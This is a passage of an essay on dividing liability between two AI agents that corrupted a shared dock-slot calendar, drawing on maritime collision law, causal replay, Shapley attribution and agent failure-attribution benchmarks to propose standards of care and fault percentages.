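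The most familiar standard is that of a reasonable human. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues for it because AI models emulate human behaviour, in fields where human behaviour has set the norm. It is easy to apply to the dock-slot case. A booking clerk who saw the clash at 14:00 and had no response by 14:03 would probably have phoned the other company. But the standard works poorly where people and software have different abilities. Software can check a calendar every second, which nobody would expect of a clerk, and it may miss context that a clerk would notice immediately.

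Another approach compares the machine with a reasonable machine of its kind. In early 2025, a sub-group of the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, discussed how the 1910 Convention would apply to maritime autonomous surface ships. Participants considered a test that asks whether a crew on board could have prevented the loss. They noted that this test fits the Convention badly because it could make an owner liable without any inquiry into fault.

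They also suggested asking what a "reasonable MASS" would do. A court would decide whether the ship's speed, course and turns were what the industry and society are entitled to expect of such a ship. Participants generally thought the standard should not be much higher than for crewed ships, which don't have to be perfect either. Some feared that a very high standard would amount to strict liability, or paying for harm regardless of fault.

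American legal scholarship includes a similar proposal for a "reasonable computer". A manufacturer would first have to prove that its machine was safer on average than a person. The court would then judge the machine's act under negligence rules, much as it would judge a person's, instead of holding the manufacturer strictly liable for a defective product.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) combines the human and machine comparisons. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. The standard becomes stricter as better algorithms spread. In the invented figures below, people corrupt a calendar once in 1,000 conflicts and AI agents once in 2,000.

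| Period | Conflicts handled by people | Conflicts handled by AI agents | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8,000, with 8 corruptions | 2,000, with 1 corruption | 0.9 per 1,000 |
| Later | 2,000, with 2 corruptions | 8,000, with 4 corruptions | 0.6 per 1,000 |

An agent that corrupts a calendar 0.7 times per 1,000 conflicts would be reasonable in the early period and negligent in the later one, even though it had not changed.

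This is a sensible way to decide whether an agent should be in use, but it doesn't work well for dividing fault after one encounter. Agent B might have an excellent record and still have behaved badly between 14:03 and 14:06. If both agents had better records than average, neither would be negligent, even though one of them ignored the rule on yielding. The result also depends on what the rate measures. Diamantis's abstract refers to how often an algorithm causes injury, whereas the formula that *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* quotes from the same article refers to how much harm it causes. An agent that rarely fails but does enormous damage when it does could pass the first test and fail the second.

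*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" based on whether the developer built in specific safeguards, such as gates that verify constraints, rather than on a comparison of outputs. The paper argues that most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess an AI system's outputs but can find out whether a particular feature was there. The standard would help with a claim that Agent B's developer left out a warning function, but not if the function was there and Agent B didn't use it.

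The remaining possibility is to treat the agent as a product and ask whether it was defective. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that the law needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That might apply if Agent B's training had included no examples of another agent failing to yield. CMI's sub-group observed that if the law accepts that a thing can be "at fault" by being defective, the 1910 Convention already works for autonomous ships. However, a finding of defect tends to focus attention on the developer and less on how the operator used the agent.

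The International Maritime Organization's safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code (IMO, 2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and settles part of the question for ships. It starts from the understanding that an autonomous ship "does not have any privilege over conventional ships" (section 8.1.1). An autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs (section 16.2), and the approval criteria are meant to achieve the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The Code is not mandatory, but the COLREGs bind ships in any case, so an owner can't ask others to keep clear just because nobody is on board.

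By analogy, an AI agent that books appointments should get no extra leeway for being an AI. Its operator has to make sure that it behaves at least as carefully as a competent human booking clerk. This gives the adjudicator a minimum standard, but leaves open whether some agents should have to meet a higher one.

### Agents that are stronger than their peers

Suppose Agent B ran on a much stronger model than other hauliers use. By 14:01 it had worked out that Agent A wasn't going to yield, two minutes before an ordinary agent could have. Whether it should have acted at 14:01 depends on whether the standard of care takes its greater ability into account.

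| Standard | What it implies for the stronger Agent B |
|---|---|
| Reasonable human | No duty to act before 14:03, unless special ability counts |
| Reasonable machine of its kind | No duty before 14:03 if "its kind" means all booking agents, but a duty from 14:01 if it means equally strong models |
| Combined human and AI rate | Passes easily at first, and makes the standard harder for weaker agents as models like it spread |
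| Product free of defects | Ignoring the prediction matters if it made the agent less safe than people were entitled to expect |

American courts do take a person's above-average skill or knowledge into account. *Operational Agency (2026)* cites this rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, and applies it to professional AI developers. *Governing AI Agents (2025)* finds a similar rule in the law on people who act for others. It warns that if AI agents built for a particular field had to meet a higher standard than general-purpose ones, large developers might stop building them, and smaller companies might supply less reliable ones instead.

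That is a serious objection to raising the standard for a whole class of models, but it has less force if the duty depends on what the agent detected in the encounter itself. If Agent B's logs show that it predicted the conflict at 14:01 but waited until 14:03 to act, it would be odd to excuse the delay because weaker agents would not have noticed the problem. Under this approach, the higher duty applies only to information that the agent had and could easily use.

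A weak model shouldn't lower the standard, though. If the haulier had chosen an agent that couldn't recognise a failure to yield until 14:05, the adjudicator should still ask whether it was reasonable to put that agent on a busy calendar. Otherwise operators could reduce their liability by buying worse software. Even with that minimum standard, some of this incentive would remain, because a stronger agent would sometimes have duties that an adequate one doesn't.

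Some scholars would reject all these comparisons. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people wrong others when they hand care over to a machine that can't perceive or act as a human would, even if that choice is reasonable. On that view, the operator should pay for the harm no matter how well the agent performed. Carey also favours strict liability for fully autonomous ships, partly because it may be impossible to establish why the software acted as it did.

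### Mistakes made in the last moments

Courts judge a ship less strictly if another ship's misconduct has suddenly put it in danger. The leading case arose from a disaster on the Thames in 1878, when the paddle steamer Princess Alice turned across the path of the Bywell Castle. The two were somewhere between 100 and 400 yards apart. In the last moments the Bywell Castle turned to starboard, towards the Princess Alice. The trial judge called this the worst manoeuvre the Bywell Castle could have made and found both ships to blame.

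The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1879 and blamed the Princess Alice alone. *Manoeuvring in the Agony of the Moment* (Crosbie, 2008) quotes both judgments. The appeal judges' nautical assessors advised that the wrong turn had no appreciable effect on the collision, which was enough to decide the case. Lord Justice James added a broader reason, which became the rule in *The Bywell Castle*. A ship that puts another in extreme peril by its own misconduct can't complain of the other's mistake, because nobody should expect "perfect presence of mind, accurate judgement, and promptitude under all circumstances".

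Later courts considered similar pleas. In the Admiralty Division's *The Fagerstrand* (1929), a steamship failed to give way to a fishing vessel, which then made a questionable late turn. The fishing vessel won. The time involved can be very short. The House of Lords' *United States Shipping Board v. Laird Line* (1924) concerned a three-second delay in giving the correct order aboard a ship.

A choice can also be reasonable even if doing nothing would have worked better. In *The Adriatic* (1879), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York excused a steamer that changed course and reversed its engine to avoid a sailing ship. The two would have missed each other if the steamer had carried on, but its officers were skilful and had used good judgement, given what they could tell from the sailing ship's changing lights.

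Software doesn't panic, so the part of this reasoning that allows for lost presence of mind doesn't apply to AI agents. The arguments about fairness and time still do. An operator whose agent created the danger is poorly placed to criticise how another agent tried to escape it. And if an agent built on a language model needs 20 seconds to choose an action, it can't make a considered choice in 10.

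Engineers can, however, prepare for emergencies. The MASS Code calls for autonomous ships to have predefined fallback states for when they can no longer operate within their limits. The steps for entering such a state should be testable and avoid harm to other ships. A calendar agent could have a much simpler fallback, such as to stop writing and send an alert. A fixed rule could do that in a fraction of a second, without waiting for the language model.

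The allowance for emergencies should therefore cover a poor choice between actions that the agent had no time to compare, but not the lack of a fallback. Hand made a similar distinction in *The T.J. Hooper*. The court accepted the masters' decision to keep going once the storm had broken, because it wasn't a plain error, but it didn't excuse the missing radios, which somebody could have put right before the voyage.

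In the dock-slot case, the haulier can't rely on this allowance. Agent A created the danger by not yielding, but Agent B had three minutes to respond, enough for nine decisions at 20 seconds each. Agent B also added to the danger by resubmitting its request throughout.

The answer might be different if the conflict had appeared only ten seconds before the corruption. The adjudicator could then excuse Agent B's hurried choice to move to another slot, even if it made matters worse. The haulier and the developer would still have to explain why the agent had no automatic stop.

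## Proving which breaches caused the harm

A breach counts against a ship only if it helped to cause the loss, which is why the Bywell Castle's wrong turn didn't count against it. In the dock-slot case, Agent A never gave way, and Agent B neither sent a warning nor stopped resubmitting. Before dividing the loss, the adjudicator has to decide whether the calendar would have survived if either agent had acted properly. That decision depends heavily on what the two operators and the calendar recorded.

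### What the logs must contain

Most large ships carry voyage data recorders, the marine equivalent of an aircraft's black box. Under the MASS Code, every autonomous ship should have one. Section 9.10 of the Code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), also calls for logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions. The data should be stored for at least 30 days, and investigators should get it on request. A remote operations centre should keep its own data in tamper-proof storage.

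By analogy, the operator of an AI agent should be able to produce these records:

| Record | What it helps to settle in the dock-slot case |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent received, including instructions, messages and calendar entries | Whether Agent A could tell that its request was the later one |
| Each tool call, with its result and any error | How often Agent B resubmitted, and how the calendar responded |
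| Messages to other agents and to people | Whether Agent B sent a warning |
| The exact model version, its settings and the software around it | Which agent an expert should replay |
| Timestamps, plus the calendar's own numbering of requests | What each agent knew, and when |
| The state of the calendar and of any random-number generator | Whether a replay starts from the right place |

Records of the agents' inputs are especially important. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of AI agent systems and tested how well software could find the step where each went wrong. One method found the right step in 30% of cases with the full record, but in only 19% without the inputs. They also found that in an older collection of failures, which recorded only the agents' outputs, a developer couldn't reliably tell what had gone wrong in at least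 21% of cases.

Thirty days is probably too short a time to keep logs for a dispute over money, since claims under the 1910 Convention expire only after two years. An operator should preserve its logs as soon as it learns of a loss.

### Missing logs, wrong clocks and unrepeatable models

A missing log is a bigger problem in a dispute between agents than in one between crewed ships, because there is no crew to question. The calendar's records can fill part of the gap. They would show every request the agents made, but not what information either agent had at the time. Participants in CMI's sub-group on autonomous ships suggested special rules on disclosing documents after collisions involving AI. They also agreed that investigators can work out proportionate fault only if AI systems can explain their decisions.

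Mismatched clocks cause subtler problems. Suppose the calendar's log shows a conflict notice going to Agent A at 14:00:00, but Agent A's log shows it arriving at 14:01:31. The retailer might argue that its agent lost a minute and a half through no fault of its own. Agent A's log then shows it making another request at 14:02:00, but the calendar's log shows that request arriving at 14:00:31. A request can't arrive before it is made, so at least one clock is wrong.

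Comparing the two messages shows the clock error. The first appears to take 91 seconds and the second minus 89. If messages are equally fast in both directions, each took (91 − 89)/2 = 1 second, and Agent A's clock was (91 + 89)/2 = 90 seconds ahead of the calendar's. Agent A received the notice at 14:00:01 by the calendar's clock, so the retailer's excuse fails.

Third, an agent may behave differently when an expert runs it again. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted language models vary even at "temperature 0", a setting meant to remove randomness, because the servers' arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests they process together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. But the haulier may well have used a hosted model, and the model's developer may have withdrawn that version before the hearing.

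The software around the model can also spoil a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and continued from each by a fixed rule, without any language model. Copies of the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator. When they restored that too, every replay matched the original.

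Two replays that agree with each other are weak evidence. An expert should first show that the replay reproduces the logged events before changing an agent's behaviour in it. If the model is too variable for an exact match, the expert can run the encounter many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

### What would have happened otherwise

The ordinary legal test is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. If the breach was a failure to act, the court asks what would have happened if the party had done its duty. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach.

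Suppose an expert in the dock-slot case restores the calendar and both agents to their state at 14:00, then runs the encounter 100 times in each of four ways. Agent A acts correctly if it yields promptly, and Agent B does so if it sends a warning and stops resubmitting.

| Agent A | Agent B | Runs in which the calendar is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as it did | Acts as it did | 90 of 100 |
| Acts as it did | Acts correctly | 10 of 100 |
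| Acts correctly | Acts as it did | 2 of 100 |
| Acts correctly | Acts correctly | 0 of 100 |

The first row is a control, in which both agents behave as badly as before. The calendar still survives 10 runs in 100. Without this control, an expert could mistake a lucky second attempt for the effect of better conduct. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar control, which it calls a placebo. It compares each corrected action with a replay of the agent's original action from the same point.

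If the frequencies are accurate, they put a minimum on the chance that a breach was necessary for the harm:

$$P(\text{necessary}) \ge \frac{P(\text{harm with the breach}) - P(\text{harm without it})}{P(\text{harm with the breach})}$$

For Agent B, the figure is (90 − 10)/90, or 89%. If Agent B had acted correctly, at most 10 of the 90 bad runs would still have gone wrong, so it would have prevented at least 80. For Agent A, the figure is (90 − 2)/90, or 98%. Both are well above 50%, so each agent's conduct counts as a but-for cause of the harm.

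With a hundred runs, sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 17% for the second row and 0.6% to 7% for the third. Both breaches remain probable causes even at the least favourable ends of these ranges. But the ranges overlap slightly, so if the operators dispute which breach was more dangerous, the expert should run the encounter a thousand times instead.

The replays still require legal judgement. The adjudicator has to tell the expert what "correctly" means, and a different view of Agent B's duties would produce different figures. The other agent must also be free to react in the replay. If the expert changes Agent B's behaviour but replays Agent A's old actions from the log, the result won't show whether a warning would have made Agent A yield.

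### Who has to prove the cause

American admiralty law reverses the burden of proof for a ship that broke a safety rule. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Pennsylvania* (1873), which arose from a collision in dense fog. The sailing ship Mary Troop was moving at about a mile an hour and ringing a bell, although the rules required a sailing ship under way to use a foghorn and reserved bells for ships not under way. The steamer Pennsylvania was going at seven knots, which was too fast for the fog.

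The court held that a ship that broke a rule meant to prevent collisions has to prove that the breach could not have contributed to the collision, not just that it probably didn't. The sailing ship's owners couldn't prove this, so the court found both ships at fault and divided the damages equally.

This is settled American law, but it conflicts with Article 6 of the 1910 Convention, which abolishes legal presumptions of fault. The conflict matters even in the United States because American courts generally apply the Convention when ships from member countries collide in international waters. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, a federal appeals court found in 1975 that the two rules were inconsistent.

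UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the 1910 Collision Convention* describes the English Channel collision that led to the best-known test. Before dawn on 14 December 2002, three ships were approaching a junction of shipping lanes in thick fog. The Kariba was heading west at about 16 knots, and the Tricolor was gradually overtaking it, half a mile behind on its starboard side. The Clary was heading north on a collision course with the Kariba. The Clary's crew planned to turn and pass behind the Kariba, but the Kariba turned sharply to starboard first and tore open the Tricolor, which sank with its cargo. None of the three ships had sounded a foghorn or radioed another ship in the 15 minutes before the collision.

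The Kariba's owner and the cargo owners asked the American courts to apply the Pennsylvania rule. The rule would have required the owners of the Clary and the Tricolor to prove that any breach of the COLREGs by their ships couldn't have contributed to the collision. The claimants argued that the rule was procedural, so an American court should follow it even in a case under the Convention. The trial court rejected the argument and found the Kariba solely to blame.

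In 2007 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that the rule didn't apply. It reasoned that such a heavy burden can decide who is liable, so the rule is substantive and Article 6 excludes it. But according to Midpage's *Otal Investments Ltd. v. M/V Clary*, the court held all three ships at fault, not just the Kariba. The trial court eventually assigned 63% of the fault to the Kariba, 20% to the Clary and 17% to the Tricolor, and the appeal court upheld that division in 2012.

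The claimants therefore lost the argument about the burden of proof but still succeeded in spreading the blame because the ordinary evidence was sufficient. The choice of rule matters more when evidence is missing or when a breach had only a small chance of making a difference.

Agent B's silence could be such a breach. Suppose Agent B sends a warning but keeps resubmitting in a further 100 replays, and 85 end in corruption instead of 90. Only 15 runs end without corruption, so the warning could have prevented at most 15 of the original 90 bad runs, or 17%. Under the but-for test, the silence was probably not a cause, and the haulier is liable only for the resubmissions. Under the Pennsylvania rule, the silence is also treated as a cause, because the haulier can't rule out that a warning would have prevented the harm.

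Article 6 still allows courts to draw conclusions from facts. In an example from CMI's sub-group, a car hits a tree early in the morning on a straight, empty road, and a court may infer that the driver fell asleep. The sub-group thought a national law presuming the autonomous ship to be at fault would violate the Convention. However, if the ship did something very strange and unexpected, a court could find in that particular case that its system must have been at fault.

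Neither rule binds AI agents, so an adjudicator or a platform has to choose. The arguments for the Pennsylvania rule are that it encourages obedience and that operators hold most of the evidence about their own agents. But an agent on a busy platform may commit many trivial breaches, and proving that a breach could not have mattered is nearly impossible when the model behaves unpredictably. The better choice is to leave the burden of proof unchanged but draw inferences against an operator that loses, alters or withholds its logs. The Tricolor litigation offers some support for this, because the trial court had to consider an alteration to the Clary's logbook when it divided the fault.

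### The last clear chance

When both sides were careless, courts once used a shortcut called the last clear chance, which made the party with the final opportunity to avoid the harm bear all of it. Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon ran over a donkey whose owner had left it fettered on a public road. The owner recovered his loss because the driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care.

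The idea made sense when a careless claimant would otherwise have recovered nothing, and it also appealed to admiralty courts that could only divide losses in half. Once courts could divide a loss by degree of fault, they had much less reason to look for a single culprit. In *The Volute* (1922), a merchant ship changed course without signalling, and a destroyer then increased speed despite the danger. The House of Lords blamed both ships because a later fault excuses an earlier one only if a clear line separates them, and these two faults were too closely connected.

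The dock-slot case shows a flaw in the old last-clear-chance rule. Agent B had the last clear chance only if the calendar processed withdrawals so slowly that Agent A ran out of time first. Responsibility for the whole $1.4 million could depend on that processing speed, which has nothing to do with how either agent behaved. The replays show that both agents' conduct mattered.

The time at which each agent could still have acted remains relevant evidence. It just no longer wipes out everything that happened before.

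### When either breach would have been enough

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when each of two breaches would have caused the harm alone. Suppose either agent, by misbehaving, would have corrupted the calendar on its own. The retailer could truthfully argue that the calendar would have been corrupted even if Agent A had behaved properly, because Agent B was misbehaving too. The haulier could make the same argument about Agent B, so the test would clear both operators.

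Computer scientists have a more exact way to handle such cases. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl represent a situation with variables and equations. Let $A = 1$ if Agent A fails to yield, $B = 1$ if Agent B misbehaves and $C = 1$ if the calendar is corrupted. For the fragile calendar,

$$C = A \lor B,$$

so either breach is enough. A typical run of the actual dock-slot case is closer to

$$C = A \land B,$$

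where both are necessary.

Under the 2005 version of their definition, a breach can be a cause even if changing it alone would make no difference. Subject to some restrictions, the outcome only has to depend on the breach once some other fact is changed. In the fragile calendar case, if Agent B had behaved properly, the outcome would have depended on Agent A's breach, so that breach was a cause. By the same reasoning, Agent B's breach was also a cause.

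The Halpern–Pearl definition also handles a breach that came too late to matter. Suppose Agent A corrupts the calendar at 14:06:00, and a second later Agent B sends a request that would have corrupted it if it had still been working. The calendar would have failed even without Agent A's breach. But the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Agent B's request did no damage. With that fact fixed, the calendar survives without Agent A's breach, so Agent A's breach was the cause and Agent B's was not.

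Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure called the degree of responsibility. It is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the breach. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. With the fragile calendar, each agent's breach has a degree of 1/2.

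In a typical run of the actual dock-slot case, both breaches have a degree of 1, since the calendar stays intact if either agent behaves properly. The degrees add up to 2, so they can't serve as shares of a loss. They also leave out probability, since they are equal even though Agent A's breach alone corrupts the calendar in 10 runs out of 100 and Agent B's alone does so in 2.

Shah uses a different measure, the Shapley value, which averages what each breach adds over every order in which the breaches could enter the picture. It starts with both agents acting correctly and no corruption:

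| Order | Added by Agent A's breach | Added by Agent B's breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's breach first | 10 runs | 80 runs |
| Agent B's breach first | 88 runs | 2 runs |
| Average | 49 runs | 41 runs |

The averages add up to the 90 bad runs, which avoids the double counting. Shah tested the method on an artificial failure that needed two bad steps together. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and its total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. The test is a useful check on the arithmetic, but real agents are messier than artificial models.

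Using calculations like these for AI agents is only a proposal, since admiralty judges normally weigh causes by judgement instead. *Operational Agency* similarly proposes that courts use a graph of causal links to trace culpability from AI systems to the people and companies behind them. Such a graph could help an adjudicator decide what to replay, but the adjudicator would still need the replays. The Shapley figures don't measure how blameworthy each breach was, so they aren't yet percentages of fault.

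### Can software find the cause?

Replays take a lot of resources, and an expert has to know which actions to change. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can find the cause by reading the transcript. The standard benchmark, Who&When, was released in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. People labelled each run with the agent responsible and the earliest step whose error caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatically generated runs average 9 steps and the hand-crafted ones 29.

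The first results were poor, with step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts, as cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Newer models do better. When Zheng and colleagues asked several of them directly for the answer, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 36%. All the percentages for those runs are multiples of 1/28, so the test set probably had only 28 transcripts.

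More elaborate methods help identify which step caused a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones, mark suspicious steps and trace how each error spread. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings and a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final count was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the error, although the error became visible only in the final count.

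Deng and colleagues also used part of a larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failures. Each was produced by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so its cause is known.

| Study | Failures | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, simple prompting | Hand-crafted part of Who&When | 82% | 39% |
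| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-runs | 220 runs from three systems | 67% | 33% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, 184 runs | 72% | 53% |
| Deng and colleagues | *Who&When Pro*, 300 text runs (89 for agent accuracy) | 85% | 80% |

The figures in the last row are encouraging, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent made itself. The models may also have room to improve. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models, which often revealed the faulty step even when the model's answer was wrong. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found 48% of faulty steps in the shorter runs, while the best prompt found 14%.

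High scores can also be misleading. In the agent failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of those agents had stopped too early and the labels placed the failure where they stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

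Even the labels treated as correct answers are uncertain. *ReCast* (2026) had three leading models label 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed on the faulty step in only 766. People had to review another 384. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows for several faulty steps in a run and grades the models' reasons. That is closer to what an adjudicator needs, since both operators can be at fault.

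Researchers also disagree about which step counts as decisive. Under the definition in Who&When, the decisive step in the dock-slot case would probably be Agent A's failure to yield at 14:00. When a later part of the system had the job of catching an earlier mistake, Chen and colleagues blame the step that failed to catch it instead of the original mistake. Agent B had a duty to act once Agent A could no longer prevent the damage alone, so under their definition the decisive step could be Agent B's. This definition is very close to the old last clear chance rule, and a tribunal that relied on software applying it might bring the rule back without noticing.

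In ReplayRCA, a model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there, so the test needs no human labels. Canale and Soulis tested 13 leading models on 62 failures. The highest-scoring model raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did, but there were 5 failures that no model could repair. A successful repair is better evidence of causation than a matching label, but it doesn't identify a breach, because there may have been no duty to take the action that would have rescued the run.

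None of this is reliable enough for a tribunal to use by itself. The best step accuracy on Who&When is just over half, and these benchmarks mostly involve agents working together on one task, rather than agents whose operators have reasons to blame each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

The software is good enough to suggest which steps an expert should replay. For example, it could search thousands of log entries for the point where Agent B began resubmitting faster, and the expert could then test whether that change mattered. The retailer and the haulier should both get the logs and the replay software so each can check the other's results.

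## Setting the percentages and working out the payments

The replays of the dock-slot case implicate both sides, Agent A because it never yielded and Agent B because it kept resubmitting. For most of the nineteenth century, an English or American admiralty court that found both sides at fault added up the damage and split it equally between them, without weighing how much each was to blame.

### From equal halves to degrees of fault

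Equal division began as a way to share losses from accidents. According to Stewart (1975), in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.*, most commentators trace it to the Laws of Oleron, a sea code of about 1150. Under that code, when a moving ship hit an anchored one, the owners split the damage equally if the moving ship's captain and crew swore it was an accident. Courts later applied the same rule when both ships were at fault. In 1824 the House of Lords overturned a Scottish decision that had divided a loss by degree of fault. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted equal division in 1855, in *The Schooner Catharine v. Dickinson*, partly because England and most lower federal courts already followed it. The court also thought equal division was the fairest rule and the best way to make both sides careful.

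The obvious weakness of splitting damages equally was that a ship slightly at fault paid as much as a grossly careless one. The Pennsylvania rule made this worse in the United States, because a minor breach of a safety rule could easily leave a ship liable for half the damage.

American judges got round the problem with the major-minor fault doctrine. If one ship's fault was glaring and enough to explain the accident, the court gave the other ship the benefit of any reasonable doubt about its own fault. A slightly careless ship could then pay nothing. Judge Learned Hand called this "a sop to Cerberus", better than nothing but a constant temptation to avoid deciding the case properly. In the dock-slot case, the doctrine would let an adjudicator treat Agent A's failure to yield as glaring and overlook three minutes of resubmissions. The retailer would then bear the whole $1.4 million.

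The case that ended equal division of damages in the United States arose on a windy night in December 1968, when the coastal tanker Mary A. Whalen turned near a breakwater outside New York Harbor and ran onto a sandbar. The Coast Guard had failed to keep the breakwater's light working, but the captain had relied on guesswork even though he had a chart, radar, a searchlight and a radiotelephone. The trial court put 75% of the fault on the ship and 25% on the Coast Guard, then ordered each side to bear half the damage, as the law required.

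In 1975 the Supreme Court unanimously replaced equal division with proportionate fault. Stewart, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that every other major maritime nation had already abandoned it, and that the difference encouraged shipowners to shop for a favourable court. He accepted that fault can be hard to measure, but saw no reason to ignore a measurement that a court had already made.

The tanker's owner also argued that equal division helps parties settle, because they have no percentages to argue over. Stewart replied that it does so only when the faults are about equal, and a proportionate rule would then give much the same result. When the faults are very unequal, the less careless party has good reason to keep litigating, hoping a court will excuse it under the major-minor doctrine. He also thought that even if equal division did produce quicker settlements, that would not justify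 unjust ones.

American courts still use equal shares as a fallback when the parties are equally at fault or when nobody can fairly measure the difference. Britain's *Maritime Conventions Act 1911*, which put the 1910 Convention into British law, includes the Convention's similar fallback.

This fallback can benefit the party more at fault when logs go missing. If the retailer is 70% at fault but the evidence disappears, equal division leaves it $240,000 better off. An adjudicator should therefore divide fault equally only when the evidence is missing for innocent reasons, and otherwise draw inferences against whoever lost it.

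### How judges weigh fault

English judges weigh how blameworthy each breach was (culpability) and how much it contributed to the harm (causative potency). For decades after the 1911 Act, lawyers thought only causation counted, until courts established in the 1960s that blameworthiness counts too.

According to the CML CMI Database, Admiralty judges often ask how many times as much to blame one ship is as the other. The answer converts into percentages. A ship that is twice as much to blame bears 67% of the liability, one that is three times as much to blame bears 75%, and one that is four times as much to blame bears 80%.

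English case law offers some broad guidance on apportioning fault. The seriousness of the faults matters more than their number, and breaking a collision rule written for the situation is usually serious. Creating a danger is usually worse than responding badly to it, and a deliberate act may be worse than an omission. Causative potency covers how much a fault contributed both to causing the collision and to the extent of the damage.

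That last distinction mattered when the container ship Ever Smart hit the tanker Alexandra 1. In 2017 the Admiralty Court put 80% of the liability on Ever Smart and 20% on the tanker, on the basis that the crossing rule didn't apply, as Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* records. After the UK Supreme Court ruled that the tanker had been the give-way ship, the same judge weighed the faults again in 2022.

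He found that the tanker had done more to cause the collision, because it had let the two ships get dangerously close, but that Ever Smart had contributed far more to the damage. Ever Smart had sped up and was travelling at 12.4 knots at impact, while the tanker was travelling at only 2.4.

Ever Smart was also much more culpable. The tanker was moving slowly while it waited for a pilot, much as the port expected. Ever Smart's master kept no look-out for the last six minutes, although the departing pilot had warned him about a vessel on his port side.

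The judge thought that calling Ever Smart twice as much to blame as the tanker understated its fault. Calling it four times as much to blame would have repeated the original 80/20 division and given no weight to the tanker's newly established breach. He hesitated between 75/25 and 70/30 and chose 70/30, a change of ten points after years of litigation over the crossing rule. The tanker's damage came to $9.3 million and Ever Smart's to $2.5 million, so Ever Smart's owners now owed a net $5.76 million instead of $6.94 million, before interest and costs.

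A more recent case, the collision between the bulk carrier Kiveli and Afina I, shows how far the weighing depends on the facts. Kiveli bore 80% of the fault. Foxton (2026) recounts in *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited* that Afina I flashed a signal lamp seven minutes before the collision, but Kiveli's watchkeeper missed it because he wasn't keeping a proper look-out. About two minutes before impact, Kiveli turned hard to port, a manoeuvre the trial judge called "catastrophic (and negligent)". EGA Legal explains that Afina I turned the correct way but not promptly enough, so its owners bore the other 20%. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal left that division in place without having to decide whether it was right.

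In March 2025, in a collision case involving three ships, the Admiralty Court put 65% of the blame on the Burgan and 35% on another vessel, according to HFW's *Navigating liability in collisions involving multiple ships*. The third ship, X-Press Mahananda, bore none of the blame because its minor faults had not helped to cause the collision. Low Partners' *The Owners of the “X-PRESS MAHANADA” v The Owners of the “BURGAN”* reports that its position had not impeded anyone. By analogy, an agent that sent badly formatted messages or logged events a second late shouldn't bear a share of the loss unless those failings helped to cause it.

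For the dock-slot case, a judge would probably start with Agent A. It broke the one rule written for this situation and created the danger, and nothing in the facts excuses it. Agent B's silence probably made no difference, so it shouldn't add to the haulier's share. Its resubmissions contributed to the harm, and it kept sending them for three minutes when a pause would have cost about $500. Even so, Agent B had priority and was reacting to Agent A's breach.

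A 70/30 split is reasonable, which makes Agent A's side a little over twice as much to blame. In six English collision cases decided between 1994 and 2011, the stand-on ship's share ranged from 20% to 40%, so 30% would not be unusual. Judges warn against relying on such comparisons, though, because the facts always differ. In *The Savina*, a stand-on ship that had increased its speed bore 60%. If the logs show that Agent B resubmitted faster and faster, the haulier's share should rise too.

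### What a formula can and can't settle

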